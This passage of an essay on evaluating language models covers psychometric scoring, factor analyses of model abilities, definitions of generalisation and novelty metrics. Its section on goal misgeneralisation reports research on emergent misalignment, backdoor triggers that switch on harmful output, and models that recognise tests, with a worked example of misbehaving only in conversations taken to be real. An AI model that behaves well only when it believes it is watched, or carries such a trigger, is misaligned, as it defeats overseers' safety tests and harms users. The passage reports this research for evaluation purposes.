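The solution is about 0.86 for Model A and −0.86 for Model B. A cognitive diagnostic model could produce a third result. If the first two questions require algebra and the last two require a remembered formula, it would classify Model A as able to do the algebra and Model B as knowing the formula, and would give no basis for ranking one above the other.

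The two ability estimates differ only because the questions differ in discrimination. If all four questions had the same value of *a*, the estimates would depend only on the number of correct answers, and the models would tie even if one had failed on easy questions and the other on hard ones.

Four answers are also far too few to rely on. Each estimate has a standard error of about 0.93, so the gap between the models could easily be due to chance. If the same pattern continued over 40 questions, chance would no longer explain the gap, but the theory would fit the answers poorly. Under the theory, Model A has a 61% chance of answering each blunt question correctly, yet it would have missed all 20. An evaluator who saw that should suspect that the questions test more than one ability.

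### When the wording changes

All three theories come from testing people, and they treat whatever ability doesn't explain as random error. Jo and Wilson think that language models violate this assumption, because a change of wording, settings or earlier conversation can shift their performance systematically. They therefore add a term for phrasing:

observed score = ability + effect of phrasing + random error

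If the effects of phrasing cancel out across all the natural ways of asking a question, an evaluator can estimate a model's ability by averaging its scores over many phrasings. But most benchmarks ask each question in only one way, and the same few people often write all the questions. Their writing style can push every score in the same direction, and adding more questions in that style won't correct the bias.

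To see how much this matters, Jo and Wilson tested seven small open models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, with one to seven billion parameters, on eight tasks. Four tasks were elementary, such as deciding which of two words comes first alphabetically or rhymes with a third. The other four came from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of tasks that earlier language models did poorly on, and covered causal judgements, film recommendations, logical fallacies and sarcasm. Jo and Wilson asked each question in 20 different wordings, drawn from a larger set that people had checked.

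Accuracy on the original wording differed from accuracy on the rewordings by up to 15 percentage points, and the direction varied. On the rhyming task, one Llama model scored lower on the original wording than on the rewordings, while a Qwen model and a Gemma model scored higher. On causal judgement, a smaller Qwen model outscored a larger one on the original wording, as did the smaller of two Gemma models, but both orders reversed on the rewordings. In a smaller trial with OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini, the differences were mostly below eight points for film recommendations and somewhat larger for graduate-level science questions. Stronger models may be less sensitive to wording, but two models on two tasks can't establish that, and neither trial covers the far more capable systems of 2026.

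Jo and Wilson then applied the different theories to the reworded results. Average accuracy and item response theory generally ranked the models in the same order. Item response theory separated them more clearly and needed fewer questions, because its adaptive test could focus on the informative ones. It also changed what some scores meant. One Qwen model was equally accurate on tasks about sarcasm and word categories, but its estimated ability was higher for word categories because those questions were harder.

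Estimates of particular skills were less stable. In the cognitive diagnostic model, film recommendations depended on social reasoning, so poor recommendations could only mean poor social reasoning. Jo and Wilson also tried a Bayesian network, a statistical model in which one skill can depend on another, and added a skill called world knowledge, which affected film recommendations and causal judgement directly and also affected social reasoning. The language models did badly on those two tasks but comparatively well on sarcasm, which also depends on social reasoning. A lack of world knowledge could now explain the bad results, and the network's estimates of social reasoning rose markedly.

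The language models' answers hadn't changed, so a report that these models are weak at social reasoning would depend on whether the evaluator had thought of world knowledge as a separate skill. The scores alone don't show which account is right, but evaluators could test this by adding a short description of each film to the prompt. If the recommendations improved a good deal, missing knowledge would be the better explanation.

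### Counting abilities

Researchers can try to identify skills from test scores instead of deciding in advance which skills exist. In factor analysis, they start with a table of many models' results on many tests and look for a few hidden variables, called factors, that would account for the correlations between tests. If the models that do well on one reading test also do well on the others, a single reading factor might explain those scores. The procedure can extract almost as many factors as there are tests, so researchers need a rule for how many to extract.

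The same scores can yield one, three or five abilities, depending on the rule for deciding how many factors to keep. Suppose there are 12 tests. A factor's strength is the amount of variation it explains, in units where each test's variation counts as 1, so the strengths of all the factors add up to 12. The five strongest factors measure 6.2, 1.4, 1.1, 0.9 and 0.7. Kaiser's rule keeps every factor stronger than 1, which gives three. A rule that the factors must explain 85% of the variation keeps five, because their strengths must total at least 10.2. Parallel analysis keeps only the factors that are stronger than their counterparts in random data. If the strongest factors in random tables of the same size typically measure 1.8, 1.6 and 1.4, it keeps only the first factor.

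Published studies of language models vary just as widely in the number of factors they find. *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2023) reports a strong general factor. *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (Burnell, Hao and colleagues, 2023) reports three factors, interpreted as reasoning, comprehension and core language modelling (predicting the next piece of text). *From Benchmarks to Skills* (Maimon, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) reports eight, including long-document comprehension and social and ethical judgement.

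| Study | Models | Tests | Rule for counting | Factors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | Parallel analysis, then changes to improve the fit | One general, one narrower |
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 | 27 | Hull method, which trades fit against simplicity | Three |
| Maimon and colleagues | 60 | 44 | Kaiser's rule and 85% of the variation | Eight |

The rule can't be the only reason the counts differ, because the studies also used different models and tests. The 12 tests behind the general factor covered mathematics, knowledge, reading and common sense. Correlations between the three knowledge tests were 0.98 or 0.99, so those three are nearly equivalent to a single test. A broader collection of tests gives separate factors more chance to appear.

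The findings of one, three and eight factors are also more compatible than they appear. Theories of human intelligence commonly include a general ability with narrower ones beneath it. The three factors of Burnell and colleagues correlate with one another at between 0.22 and 0.51, so there could be a more general factor above them. Maimon and colleagues assume that skills are uncorrelated, so their analysis could not have found such correlations among its eight factors. They say that they don't claim to have found the one correct number.

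None of the three studies gives strong evidence for the exact number of factors it reports. Ilić and Gignac's parallel analysis suggested one factor, but a model with only that factor fitted the scores badly. They got an acceptable fit after adding the narrower factor and allowing three pairs of tests to correlate in ways the factors didn't explain. The three-factor solution scored 0.70 on a fit index for which social scientists usually want at least 0.90. The low score is unsurprising because the study had barely more models than tasks. A second method that handles small samples better produced a similar grouping.

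Naming the factors also takes judgement, because two people could look at the same group of tests and name different abilities. BBQ, the social-bias test, is one of the tests most closely tied to Burnell and colleagues' reasoning factor, and Desai and colleagues also found that its scores track reasoning benchmarks. In the largest collection of tests, one of the eight factors combines symbolic mathematics with the scoring of faithful summaries. Maimon and colleagues named it "precision and fidelity", using a procedure in which language models propose the names.

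### Separating ability from size

A general factor might also reflect the differences in model size that complicate Desai and colleagues' correlations. Kearns (2026) examines this in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, with 4,395 models and 19 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard. The average correlation between tasks was 0.64. It fell to 0.48 after Kearns subtracted from each model's score on each task the score predicted by its parameter count.

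Size therefore explains part of the tendency to do well at everything, but much of that tendency remains. A correlation of 0.48 is within the range of 0.45 to 0.50 that Ilić and Gignac cite as typical of human ability tests. Size also matters much more on some tasks than on others, explaining 52% of the variation on a task about humorous edits to names but only 12% on a logic puzzle about who is lying. The remaining correlation could reflect a general ability, but also differences in the quantity or quality of training data, which a parameter count doesn't measure.

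Subtracting size altogether would be a mistake if larger models really are more capable. Older children read better than younger ones, and a reading test that removed every effect of age would miss much of what children learn. Kearns deals with this by making size one cause of ability instead of a nuisance to be removed:

ability = effect of size + everything else about the model

task score = weighted sum of abilities + measurement error

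The effect of size is proportional to the logarithm of the parameter count, so each doubling of the count adds the same amount to an ability. Kearns reports that this structure removes the dominant factor that had been a proxy for size, and fits the data better than ordinary factor analysis after accounting for the extra complexity.

Kearns also tested how well the new structure predicts scores, by leaving out one task at a time and estimating the abilities from the others. The lowest 80% of scores on the missing task were used to learn how those abilities relate to it, and the top 20% were then predicted. The predictions were more accurate than those of an established method that combines benchmark scores without allowing for measurement error. This supports the estimated abilities better than a good fit to known scores would, although every task came from the same collection. Public leaderboards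 also contain many near-copies of the same models. Ilić and Gignac cut 3,862 entries to 591 for this reason, so the thousands of models in Kearns's sample may amount to far fewer independent cases.

### Fixing the abilities in advance

In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) object that the factors found in this way depend too much on the particular models and benchmarks in the sample. Their alternative, ADeLe ("annotated demand levels"), starts by rating each question on 18 scales, from 0 for no demand to 5 or more. Eleven scales cover cognitive abilities such as logical reasoning and understanding other minds, and five cover fields of knowledge. The other two measure how unusual a question is and how much work it involves.

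A classic puzzle about where Sally will look for a marble that someone moved without her knowing might rate 4 for understanding other minds and 0 for quantitative reasoning. The scale for the amount of work helps separate long exercises from ones that require more ability. A model that gets each simple addition right 95% of the time has only about a 60% chance of getting ten in a row right, assuming that its errors are independent, even though ten additions require no more mathematical ability than one. Zhou and colleagues also rate how easily a question could be answered by guessing, since multiple-choice options can raise a model's score without reflecting greater ability.

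A language model rated 16,108 questions from 63 tasks on the scales, after the researchers compared its ratings with human ones. To profile another model, an evaluator runs it on these questions and plots how its success rate changes as each demand rises. Each curve yields an ability level on the same scale as the demands. If a model has an ability of 2 where a question demands 4, the evaluator can predict failure and name the likely reason. Unlike a factor score, the profile doesn't change when someone adds other models to the sample.

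Zhou and colleagues applied the method to 15 language models. A model's knowledge depended mostly on its size, while models that write out long chains of reasoning did better at logic, mathematics and, more surprisingly, understanding other minds. Many benchmarks made demands that their builders hadn't mentioned, or lacked questions at some levels of the ability they were supposed to test.

The claim about prediction rests on a separate program that learns from the demand ratings and a model's past results. It predicted success on individual questions better than programs that used the question's text, and its advantage was greatest on tasks and benchmarks that were new to it. This is good evidence that the scales capture something that carries over from one test to another. Cambridge Judge Business School's *New study's model predicts how AI will perform on unseen tasks* (2026), which announced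 the study's publication in *Nature*, says that the profile can predict performance on "any tasks". Results from fifteen models answering written questions can't support that claim, particularly for long jobs in which a system has to use software and recover from its own mistakes.

The announcement also says the study resolves the debate over whether AI can reason, because the two sides were using tests that demanded very different levels of the same abilities. That would explain why a model passes one reasoning test and fails another, and an evaluator can check this by rating the demands of both tests. But the explanation won't satisfy someone who thinks a model reasons only if it gives the same answer when the wording changes, or only if it uses a general method.

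### Whether a benchmark needs a theory

Many engineers would say that a benchmark is a tool for improving a product and needs no theory of hidden abilities. An average score is quick to compute and easy to explain, and a shared benchmark lets many teams see whether a change has helped. On this view, exactly what the test measures matters little as long as scores go up when models become more useful.

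Jo and Wilson accept that such benchmarks are legitimate, but reply that an average still contains assumptions about which differences matter and which are noise. They propose a standard "Evaluation Card" for stating these assumptions, and argue that doing so needn't slow anyone down. Their reply is most persuasive when a score is used outside the team that produced it. An engineer choosing between two versions of one model may need to know only which does better on the company's own tasks. But a company that publishes the same score as evidence of "reasoning" is making a claim about something beyond the test, and the score's usefulness to engineers doesn't support that claim.

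Others would judge a benchmark by how well it predicts failures, accidents or user satisfaction after release. Jo and Wilson agree that such outcomes should be the final test, but think a theory helps clarify what a score predicts. Work by Kearns and by Zhou and colleagues gives this some support, since in both cases a more explicit account of ability led to better predictions on new tasks.

In *On the Measure of a Model*, Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025) reject the idea of a hidden trait. They note that the models that do better on ARC, a set of abstract puzzles often treated as a test of intelligence, are not always the ones people prefer to use. They would instead measure generality, meaning how broadly and reliably a model performs, and argue that this doesn't require assuming an underlying intelligence. For example, someone building a robot to play handball, badminton and polo can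 test it at all three without believing in "athletic intelligence".

Dhar and colleagues don't think a plain average is enough, because two models can have the same average even though one fails only on trivial tasks and the other only on the hardest. They arrange tasks by difficulty, plot how success falls as difficulty rises, and define generality as the inverse of the curve's spread. This method doesn't assume a hidden trait in the model, but it requires a theory of task difficulty. The generality score can also give odd results if read as a measure of capability. Under their formula, a model that solves everything up to difficulty 4 and nothing beyond it is only one-eighth as general as a model that stops at difficulty 1.

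## What counts as generalisation

Most researchers say that a system generalises when it succeeds on cases that differ from the ones it learned from. They disagree about how the cases must differ, and some don't think success on such cases is enough. Dhar and colleagues instead score a model's generality by how its success falls as tasks get harder, regardless of which tasks it was trained on.

Suppose a small model learns to add from a million sums of numbers with up to five digits. It solves 99% of new five-digit sums, but only 60% of ten-digit sums. Whether it has generalised depends on which definition you use.

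### New cases from the same source

The standard test in machine learning is to shuffle a collection of examples, train a model on one part and count its errors on the rest. Both parts come from the same source, so the error rate estimates how often the model would be wrong on new cases of the same kind. *Aligning Generalisation Between Humans and Machines* (Ilievski, Hammer and colleagues, 2024) describes the mathematics behind this. One theory gives the conditions under which a model fitted to a random sample will probably make few errors on new data from the same distribution. Another is based on how much a system can store, because a system that could memorise any set of answers could fit them without finding a pattern. By the standard test, the adding model generalises, with an error rate of 1%.

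The ten-digit sums are outside the range the model learned from, which machine-learning researchers call a distribution shift. Ilievski and colleagues point out that theory offers no general guarantee of performance in such cases, so researchers have to measure it. Here the error rate rises to 40%. If the model worked column by column and were equally reliable in every column, 99% accuracy on five-digit sums would imply about 98% on ten-digit sums, so something about the longer sums must be causing errors beyond ordinary slips.

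For decades, language researchers mostly tested models only on data that had been shuffled and then split into training and test sets. In *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP*, Hupkes, Giulianelli and colleagues (2022) describe how this came to look inadequate. Scores on GLUE, a popular set of language tests, rose from between 60 and 70 to above 90 in less than a year, while other studies kept finding that high-scoring models relied on shortcuts, such as BERT's use of shared words. Testing on shuffled data doesn't expose such a shortcut, because the shortcut works equally well on the training and test sets.

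### The GenBench taxonomy

Hupkes and colleagues responded with a classification called GenBench, which they applied to 619 experiments in 449 papers. It has five axes, and the adding test can be classified on each.

| Axis | Main options | The adding test |
|---|---|---|
| Motivation | Practical use, comparison with people, whether the model learned the intended task, fairness | Whether the model learned to add |
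| Type | Compositional, structural, across tasks, across languages, across domains, robustness | Compositional |
| Data shift | In the inputs, in the right answer to a given input, or in both | In the inputs |
| Source of the shift | Natural, natural data split on purpose, partly generated, fully generated | Fully generated |
| Stage | Between any two of pretraining, further training and testing | Between training and testing |

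Compositional generalisation here means recombining familiar elements systematically, as in solving a longer sum with familiar steps. Structural generalisation concerns grammatical form, and robustness concerns avoiding shortcuts in the training data. A longer sum changes the input but not the rule that gives the right answer. Switching the test to binary without warning would change the rule, so the right answer to 1 + 1 would change from 2 to 10.

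The taxonomy has no pass mark, so how much a model's failures matter depends on the purpose of the evaluation. A shop owner whose prices never exceed five digits has no practical reason to care if the model fails on longer sums. Researchers who want to know whether the model learned the intended task would treat those failures as proof that it didn't. Someone comparing the model with people would first have to find out how often people get ten-digit sums wrong.

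To place a test on these axes, testers need to know what the model was trained on, and outsiders usually don't know this for large language models. A tester can invent a word to see whether a model forms its plural correctly, but can't be sure that the word is absent from the training data. Ilievski and colleagues cite a study in which ChatGPT did surprisingly well on benchmarks published before its release and much worse on later ones, a likely sign of contamination.

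### Abstraction, extension and analogy

Cognitive scientists are more interested in what a learner takes away from its examples. Ilievski and colleagues separate three things that people call generalisation: a process, its product, and the use of that product on new cases. The process may be abstraction, which forms a general idea from particular cases, extension, which applies an existing idea more widely, or analogy, which adapts the idea to a different setting. A child abstracts the rule for carrying by working it out from a few sums, and extends it by using it on longer numbers. To add hours and minutes, where the carry comes at 60, the child has to adapt the rule by analogy.

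The product of generalisation may be a rule, a concept, a typical example or a set of remembered cases. According to Ilievski and colleagues, people tend to form sparse concepts that they can combine and transfer, whereas statistical models tend to learn patterns that work on inputs similar to the training data. On this account, the adding model's score of 60% doesn't show whether it generalised. A cognitive scientist would want to see which sums it got wrong. If most of the errors are in sums where a carry passes through many columns, the model may have learned an incomplete rule. If it fails on long sums with no carrying at all, it may be failing to match up the digits it should add together.

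Generalising can also go too far. Ilievski and colleagues count both human stereotypes and language models' false but confident statements as overgeneralisation. They also note that some tasks require memory, since nobody can work out the capital of France from general principles.

Some papers credit people with generalising from very few examples, and explain this by the common sense that people bring to a new task from evolution and experience. If so, the examples are only part of what a person has learned from, and a fair comparison with a machine would also have to count the evolution and experience.

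### Efficiency in acquiring skills

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), the AI researcher François Chollet defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires skills over a range of tasks, given its prior knowledge, its experience and how difficult it is to generalise to those tasks.

Chollet distinguishes degrees of generalisation by how far the system or its developer could have anticipated the new situation. Local generalisation means handling new cases of a known task, such as new photographs for a program that has learned to tell cats from dogs. Broad generalisation means handling unforeseen situations across a wide category of related tasks, like a household robot that can make coffee in a kitchen it has never entered. Extreme generalisation, for which humans are the standard example, means handling entirely new tasks that share only abstract features with anything the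 system has encountered before.

Practice can produce skill without much generalisation because a developer can keep adding examples until few unfamiliar cases remain. Even a lookup table could score well if it covered enough of the questions. Programmers can get the same effect by building the solution into the system. ARC Prize, the organisation that runs Chollet's abstract puzzle tests, warns that unlimited data or built-in knowledge hides how well a system generalises. OpenAI's program for the video game Dota 2 played the equivalent of 45,000 years of games, so its victories over champions who had played for a few years don't show that it learned the game efficiently.

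Without its weights and averages over possible courses of training, Chollet's formula is roughly

intelligence ≈ average over tasks of (skill × generalisation difficulty) / (prior knowledge + experience)

Generalisation difficulty is the share of the solution that a learner couldn't get from the shortest program that solves the training problems. This definition gives an odd result for the adding model. With a million sums to fit, the shortest program that solves them all is probably ordinary addition, which works at any length. The difficulty of going from five digits to ten is then close to zero, so the formula gives any system hardly any credit for doing it. A model that needed a million examples and still failed on 40% of the longer sums would look very inefficient.

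Nobody can calculate the formula's score exactly, because no procedure can find the shortest program for every problem. Chollet's puzzles approximate it by relying on a small stock of basic knowledge, such as objects and counting, and by giving only a few examples of each new rule. Developers can still practise on similar puzzles, and scores on the latest version, ARC-AGI-3, also depend heavily on the harness.

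People also disagree about what the definition covers. ARC Prize defines artificial general intelligence as a system that learns as efficiently as humans do. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a reply to Chollet written as a dialogue, accepts efficient learning as a sign of intelligence but doubts that the everyday idea of intelligence reduces to it. An employer might share that doubt, since a system that learned slowly but can now do the job is still useful.

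### Three kinds of new mathematics problem

In *OMEGA*, Sun, Hu and colleagues (2025) tried to test three kinds of generalisation within mathematics. The three kinds follow the philosopher Margaret Boden's work on creativity. The benchmark generates problems from 40 templates in arithmetic, algebra, combinatorics, number theory, geometry and logic. A program computes the answers, and the difficulty of each template can be raised in steps.

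| Kind | Practice problems | Test problems | Gain on the test after practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploratory: the same method on harder cases | Count the rectangles in an octagon | Count them in a twelve-sided figure | 53 points in logic puzzles, 8 in geometry |
| Compositional: two known skills together | Find common factors of integers; find the roots of polynomials | Find the common factor of two polynomials | None for this pair; 15 points at best elsewhere |
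| Transformative: a different method | Solve an equation by trying likely roots | Solve one that needs an unusual substitution | Little or none; accuracy often stayed at 0% |

The gains come from an experiment with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model with about seven billion parameters. Sun and colleagues trained it on 1,000 problems in each setting using reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever leads to correct answers. They then compared its accuracy on familiar and unfamiliar problems before and after training.

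Training nearly always improved accuracy on familiar problems. In one compositional setting, accuracy on rotated polygons rose by almost 70 percentage points from 13%, but the model remained poor at problems that combined this skill with another. In exploratory settings, which test harder versions of the training problems, the gains also stopped as difficulty increased. Training on the two easiest levels of a common-factor task raised accuracy on the third level from 6% to 10%, but accuracy on the fifth level stayed at 3% even after training on the first four.

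The transformative results are harder to interpret. On one task about matrices, the model scored 70% on the supposedly unfamiliar version before any practice, and practice lowered this by 30 points. Although the 1,000 practice problems didn't cover the required method, the model had evidently learned it earlier. In the one setting with a noticeable gain, of 10 points, the model still used the familiar method and succeeded only on variants simple enough for that method to work. A correct answer to a transformative problem therefore doesn't prove that the model changed its approach. The study also tested a small model after a short course of practice, so it provides limited evidence about larger models trained for much longer.

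Sun and colleagues separately tested four leading models of early 2025, including DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o4-mini, without further training. Accuracy fell from near perfect towards zero as problems got harder. On a family of counting problems, repeated attempts helped at the easier levels, but no attempt succeeded at the sixth level, even though a standard method would need to track only 36 intermediate states.

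DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning suggests that poor arithmetic doesn't fully explain the failures. On the matrix task, the share of its reasoning spent on calculation fell from about 65% at the easiest level to below 40% at the hardest, while the share spent on guesses rose. Its calculations also became more accurate. Even at the easiest level, the model had reached the correct answer and then abandoned it in about 38% of its wrong responses. A tester who reads only final answers would count these as failures to solve the problem.

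### The Illusion of Thinking

Sun and colleagues say that their results agree with *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), a better-known paper by Apple researchers from the same month. The Apple researchers tested models that write out long chains of reasoning before answering. They wanted to avoid familiar mathematics tests because of contamination. Models had done worse on the 2025 AIME, an American mathematics competition, than on the 2024 one, while people had done better, which suggests that the models had seen some of the older questions.

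"The Illusion of Thinking" tests models on four puzzles that can be made longer without changing the rules. In the Tower of Hanoi, the solver moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for *n* disks takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so five disks need 31 moves and ten need 1,023. In River Crossing, pairs of actors and agents cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is present. The other two puzzles involve swapping two sets of checkers and restacking blocks. The models had to list their moves, and a program checked each one.

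Shojaee and colleagues compared models with and without long reasoning, such as the two modes of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, using 25 attempts at each puzzle size and allowing up to 64,000 tokens. The ordinary models did as well or better on small puzzles. Reasoning helped on medium ones, but accuracy fell to zero for both kinds of model on large ones. Near the size at which their accuracy reached zero, the reasoning models also began to write less, although they were well below the token limit. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models "fail to develop generalizable problem-solving capabilities for planning tasks". Their standard resembles extension in the cognitive scientists' sense and exploratory generalisation in OMEGA, since a solver with the general method should keep using it successfully as the puzzle grows.

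Within days, Lawsen (2025) replied in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* that the design of the test had caused the collapse. Lawsen credits the language model Claude Opus with most of the writing, and this version corrects several errors in an earlier one. Its most damaging point is that River Crossing has no solution for six or more pairs when the boat holds three, yet the test included puzzles of that size and marked every answer wrong. Those results are therefore not evidence about reasoning. The objection doesn't apply to River Crossing with five pairs or fewer, or to the other three puzzles.

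Lawsen also argues that the models hit limits on answer length. At about ten tokens per move, a list of moves for 12 disks takes roughly 41,000 tokens and one for 13 takes 82,000, so no model could have written out the larger solutions in full. However, most models failed before nine disks, and a list for eight takes only about 2,600 tokens, a small fraction of the limit. Lawsen acknowledges this and suggests that the models chose to stop early, citing someone else's replication in which a model wrote that it would stop "to avoid making this too long".

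If that is what happened, the failures resemble refusals, and an evaluator who followed Harding and Sharadin would not count them as attempts. An evaluator should be able to check this by separating the answers that break off early from those that contain an illegal move, since a preference for short answers can't explain an illegal third move.

When Lawsen asked several models for a short program that would solve the Tower of Hanoi with 15 disks, they nearly always wrote a correct one, though he ran too few trials for a precise estimate. The models could therefore state the general method, but they may have remembered the program, since the puzzle is a standard exercise in programming courses. Stating the method is also a different task from carrying it out over thousands of moves without a mistake.

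Small errors also compound over a long list of moves, as they do over a run of additions. A model that gets each move right 99% of the time and can't correct itself will solve the five-disk puzzle in 73% of attempts, the eight-disk puzzle in 8%, and the ten-disk puzzle almost never. A graph of these results would show a collapse, even though the model is equally reliable on every move. Compounding errors can't fully explain Apple's results, because they don't explain why the models wrote less reasoning on the hardest puzzles.

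Later experiments separated some of these explanations. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, repeated two of the puzzles. Models solved River Crossing with more than 100 pairs when they were given only solvable versions. But they still struggled with the Tower of Hanoi at around eight disks, even when they could work through it in stages, so output limits weren't the only problem.

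*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha et al., 2025) tested execution on its own by giving models the plan and the information they needed to keep a running total. Models were more likely to make a mistake when they could see their earlier mistakes, so errors don't accumulate at a constant rate. Reasoning before each answer largely removed this effect. GPT-5, released two months after the Apple paper, could carry out more than 1,000 steps in one go.

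In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson and colleagues (2025) then used a language model to complete the 20-disk puzzle, which takes 1,048,575 moves. They gave the model the strategy, asked for one move at a time and used repeated votes to catch errors. The result shows that language models can take part in long exact computations, though it isn't the unaided success that Shojaee and colleagues were looking for.

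The original results therefore support a narrower conclusion than Apple's researchers drew. The models of early 2025 could not reliably write out long solutions in a single answer, even when they could describe the method. People can still disagree about whether that is a failure to generalise, because the program may satisfy someone who requires an abstract rule but not someone who requires the rule to work in longer cases. OMEGA is less vulnerable to Lawsen's objections, since Sun and colleagues generated problems with known answers and checked that typical solutions would fit within the models' limits.

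### When the wrong goal carries over

In all these accounts, a system that fails to generalise fails at the task. Safety researchers also worry about goal misgeneralisation, in which a system keeps its skill in a new setting but uses it to pursue the wrong goal. A propensity, or disposition, carries over along with the skill.

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco and colleagues (2022) trained an agent to play CoinRun, a simple video game. They rewarded it for reaching a coin, which was always at the far right of the level during training. When they moved the coin, the agent still jumped over obstacles and avoided enemies, but it often ran past the coin to the end of the level. Seeking the coin and running to the right had earned the same rewards throughout training, so the training results couldn't show which of the two the agent had learned. "Goal" here is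 a description that predicts behaviour, and doesn't imply that the agent wants anything.

*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah et al., 2022) describes a similar case in arithmetic. The researchers gave a language model example conversations in which the assistant had to ask for two missing values before evaluating an expression. When the model then received an expression with nothing missing, it could still calculate the answer, but it had picked up the habit of asking first and often began with a pointless question such as "What's 6?"

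In these cases the new behaviour stays close to the training task. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley and colleagues (2025) found a change in behaviour that spread much further. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote code with security flaws without telling the user. The model then wrote insecure code in more than 80% of new coding tasks, so the training had generalised well in the ordinary machine-learning sense. But in conversations that had nothing to do with code, the model also sometimes said that AI should enslave humans, or gave dangerous advice. Its answers were misaligned, meaning hostile or harmful in ways its developers would not want, 20% of the time on eight selected questions and about 6% of the time on a broader set. The original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to the eight questions.

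The eight questions were chosen partly because they brought out the effect, so the lower figure is a better guide to how widely the effect spreads. Another language model scored the answers, which adds some uncertainty, but not enough to explain a rise from zero.

In a control experiment, Betley and colleagues kept the insecure code but had the user request it for teaching a computer security class. Training on this version produced almost no misaligned answers, so the code alone doesn't account for the effect. One explanation is that the original examples fit the behaviour of an assistant willing to harm its users, and that training strengthened this broader pattern. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, by Wang and colleagues at OpenAI (2025), supports this explanation. They found patterns of internal activity resembling a "toxic persona", and adjusting these patterns could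 increase or reduce the misalignment. Training on a few hundred examples of good behaviour largely restored a model to normal.

These results also matter for safety tests. Suppose developers train a model to behave well, using conversations that look like tests. The model could learn to behave well in general or only when a conversation looks like a test, and both would fit the training equally well. As with the coin, the developers can't tell which one the model has learned until it has a conversation that doesn't look like a test, which may first happen when the public is using it.

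Betley and colleagues trained a model to write insecure code only when a particular marker appeared in the request. Without the marker, fewer than 0.1% of its answers to the selected questions were misaligned, and with the marker about half were. A test that never included the marker would have made the model look safe. Models can also pick up cues that nobody planted. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham and colleagues (2025) asked models to distinguish test conversations from real ones. Given one of each, Gemini 2.5 Pro would rate the test as more test-like about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people.

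A model that recognises a test may not behave differently in it, but if it does, the measured rate of misbehaviour can be very wrong. Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of the conversations it takes to be real and in none of those it takes to be tests. If it classifies 95% of each kind correctly, testers will see misbehaviour in 0.5% of conversations, while users will see it in 9.5%. Running more of the same tests would only give a more precise estimate of the 0.5%.

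Evaluators can look for this difference by giving a model the same request with more or fewer signs that it is a test, or by using tasks taken from real conversations. A change in behaviour would show that the original result doesn't carry over to ordinary use. Unchanged behaviour is reassuring only to the extent that the model can't distinguish the more realistic version from ordinary use.

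## What counts as novel or creative

A model that correctly adds two numbers it has never seen together has generalised, but we would not normally call its answer creative. Tests of generalisation change the question and check whether the answer is still right, while tests of novelty compare the answer with a reference, such as the training data, people's answers or the literature of a field. The choice of comparison can change whether a model is judged creative. *Evaluating LLM Creativity through Long-Tail Performance* (2026) notes that researchers who measure distances in meaning report strong creative performance by language models, while those who use experts' scoring guides find substantial limitations.

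### Text that a model didn't copy

The simplest definition is that a text is novel if it doesn't appear in the model's training data. This definition is useful for checking for plagiarism, and GPT-2, an early language model, tended to copy long passages. It is also objective, because two people who search the same data for the same words will get the same result.

Researchers apply it by looking for n-grams, which are runs of *n* consecutive words. Ximing Lu and colleagues built their Creativity Index (2025) this way. For each length from 5 to 12 words, they work out the share of words in a passage that don't belong to any run of at least that length found on the web. They then add up the eight shares:

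Creativity Index = U₅ + U₆ + … + U₁₂

If every word of a passage belongs to a matching run of seven words, and no run longer than seven words matches, the shares for lengths 5 to 7 are 0 and the shares for the other five lengths are 1, so the passage scores 5 out of a possible 8.

N-gram novelty takes no account of meaning, as two invented sentences show:

- He missed her most when she was home.
- He buttered her Tuesday until the stairs agreed.

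Each sentence contains six three-word sequences. Suppose a search finds all six from the sentence about missing someone, but only "he buttered her" and "Tuesday until the" from the nonsense sentence. The nonsense sentence then scores 67% for novelty, and the sentence about missing someone scores 0%.

Searching for longer runs of words doesn't solve the problem. A vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10³² different eight-word runs, but the largest collections of text contain only about 10¹² to 10¹³ words, so even a dull sentence may contain a run that nobody has written before. A model could also get a high novelty score by retelling *Cinderella* in new wording.

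### Answers that few others would give

Psychologists usually judge originality by comparing an answer with what other people would say. *Thinking and Intelligence*, an introductory psychology text, defines an original idea as one with a low probability. By this definition, the retold *Cinderella* is unoriginal even if its wording is fresh, because many people could have thought of the same plot. An evaluator can apply this definition without knowing what was in the model's training data, which helps when the developer keeps that data secret.

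One way to measure improbability is to ask how well a language model could have predicted the text. Perplexity is the usual score:

perplexity = exp(−average of ln P(each word, given the words before it))

A perplexity of 20 means the model was as uncertain at each step as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely words, although the calculation uses tokens, which can be parts of words. Perplexity measures how surprising the wording is, so nonsense can score high on it, as it can on n-gram novelty.

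The Divergent Association Task, which Jay Olson and colleagues published in 2021, measures distance in meaning instead. It asks for ten nouns that are as different from one another as possible. Software represents each noun as a vector, a list of numbers arranged so that words with related meanings point in similar directions. For two words whose vectors are at an angle θ, the distance is

distance = 100 × (1 − cos θ)

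The score is the average distance between words, taken over all 21 pairs among the first seven valid words. "Cat" and "dog" would be close together, while "cat" and "treaty" would be much further apart.

The test works reasonably well for people. Their scores correlate with those on older creativity tests, such as listing unusual uses for an everyday object, and change little when they retake it. It also needs no human markers. However, the test is informative about people because it draws on their ability to search their memories, and a computer can get unrelated words by other means.

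### Original and effective

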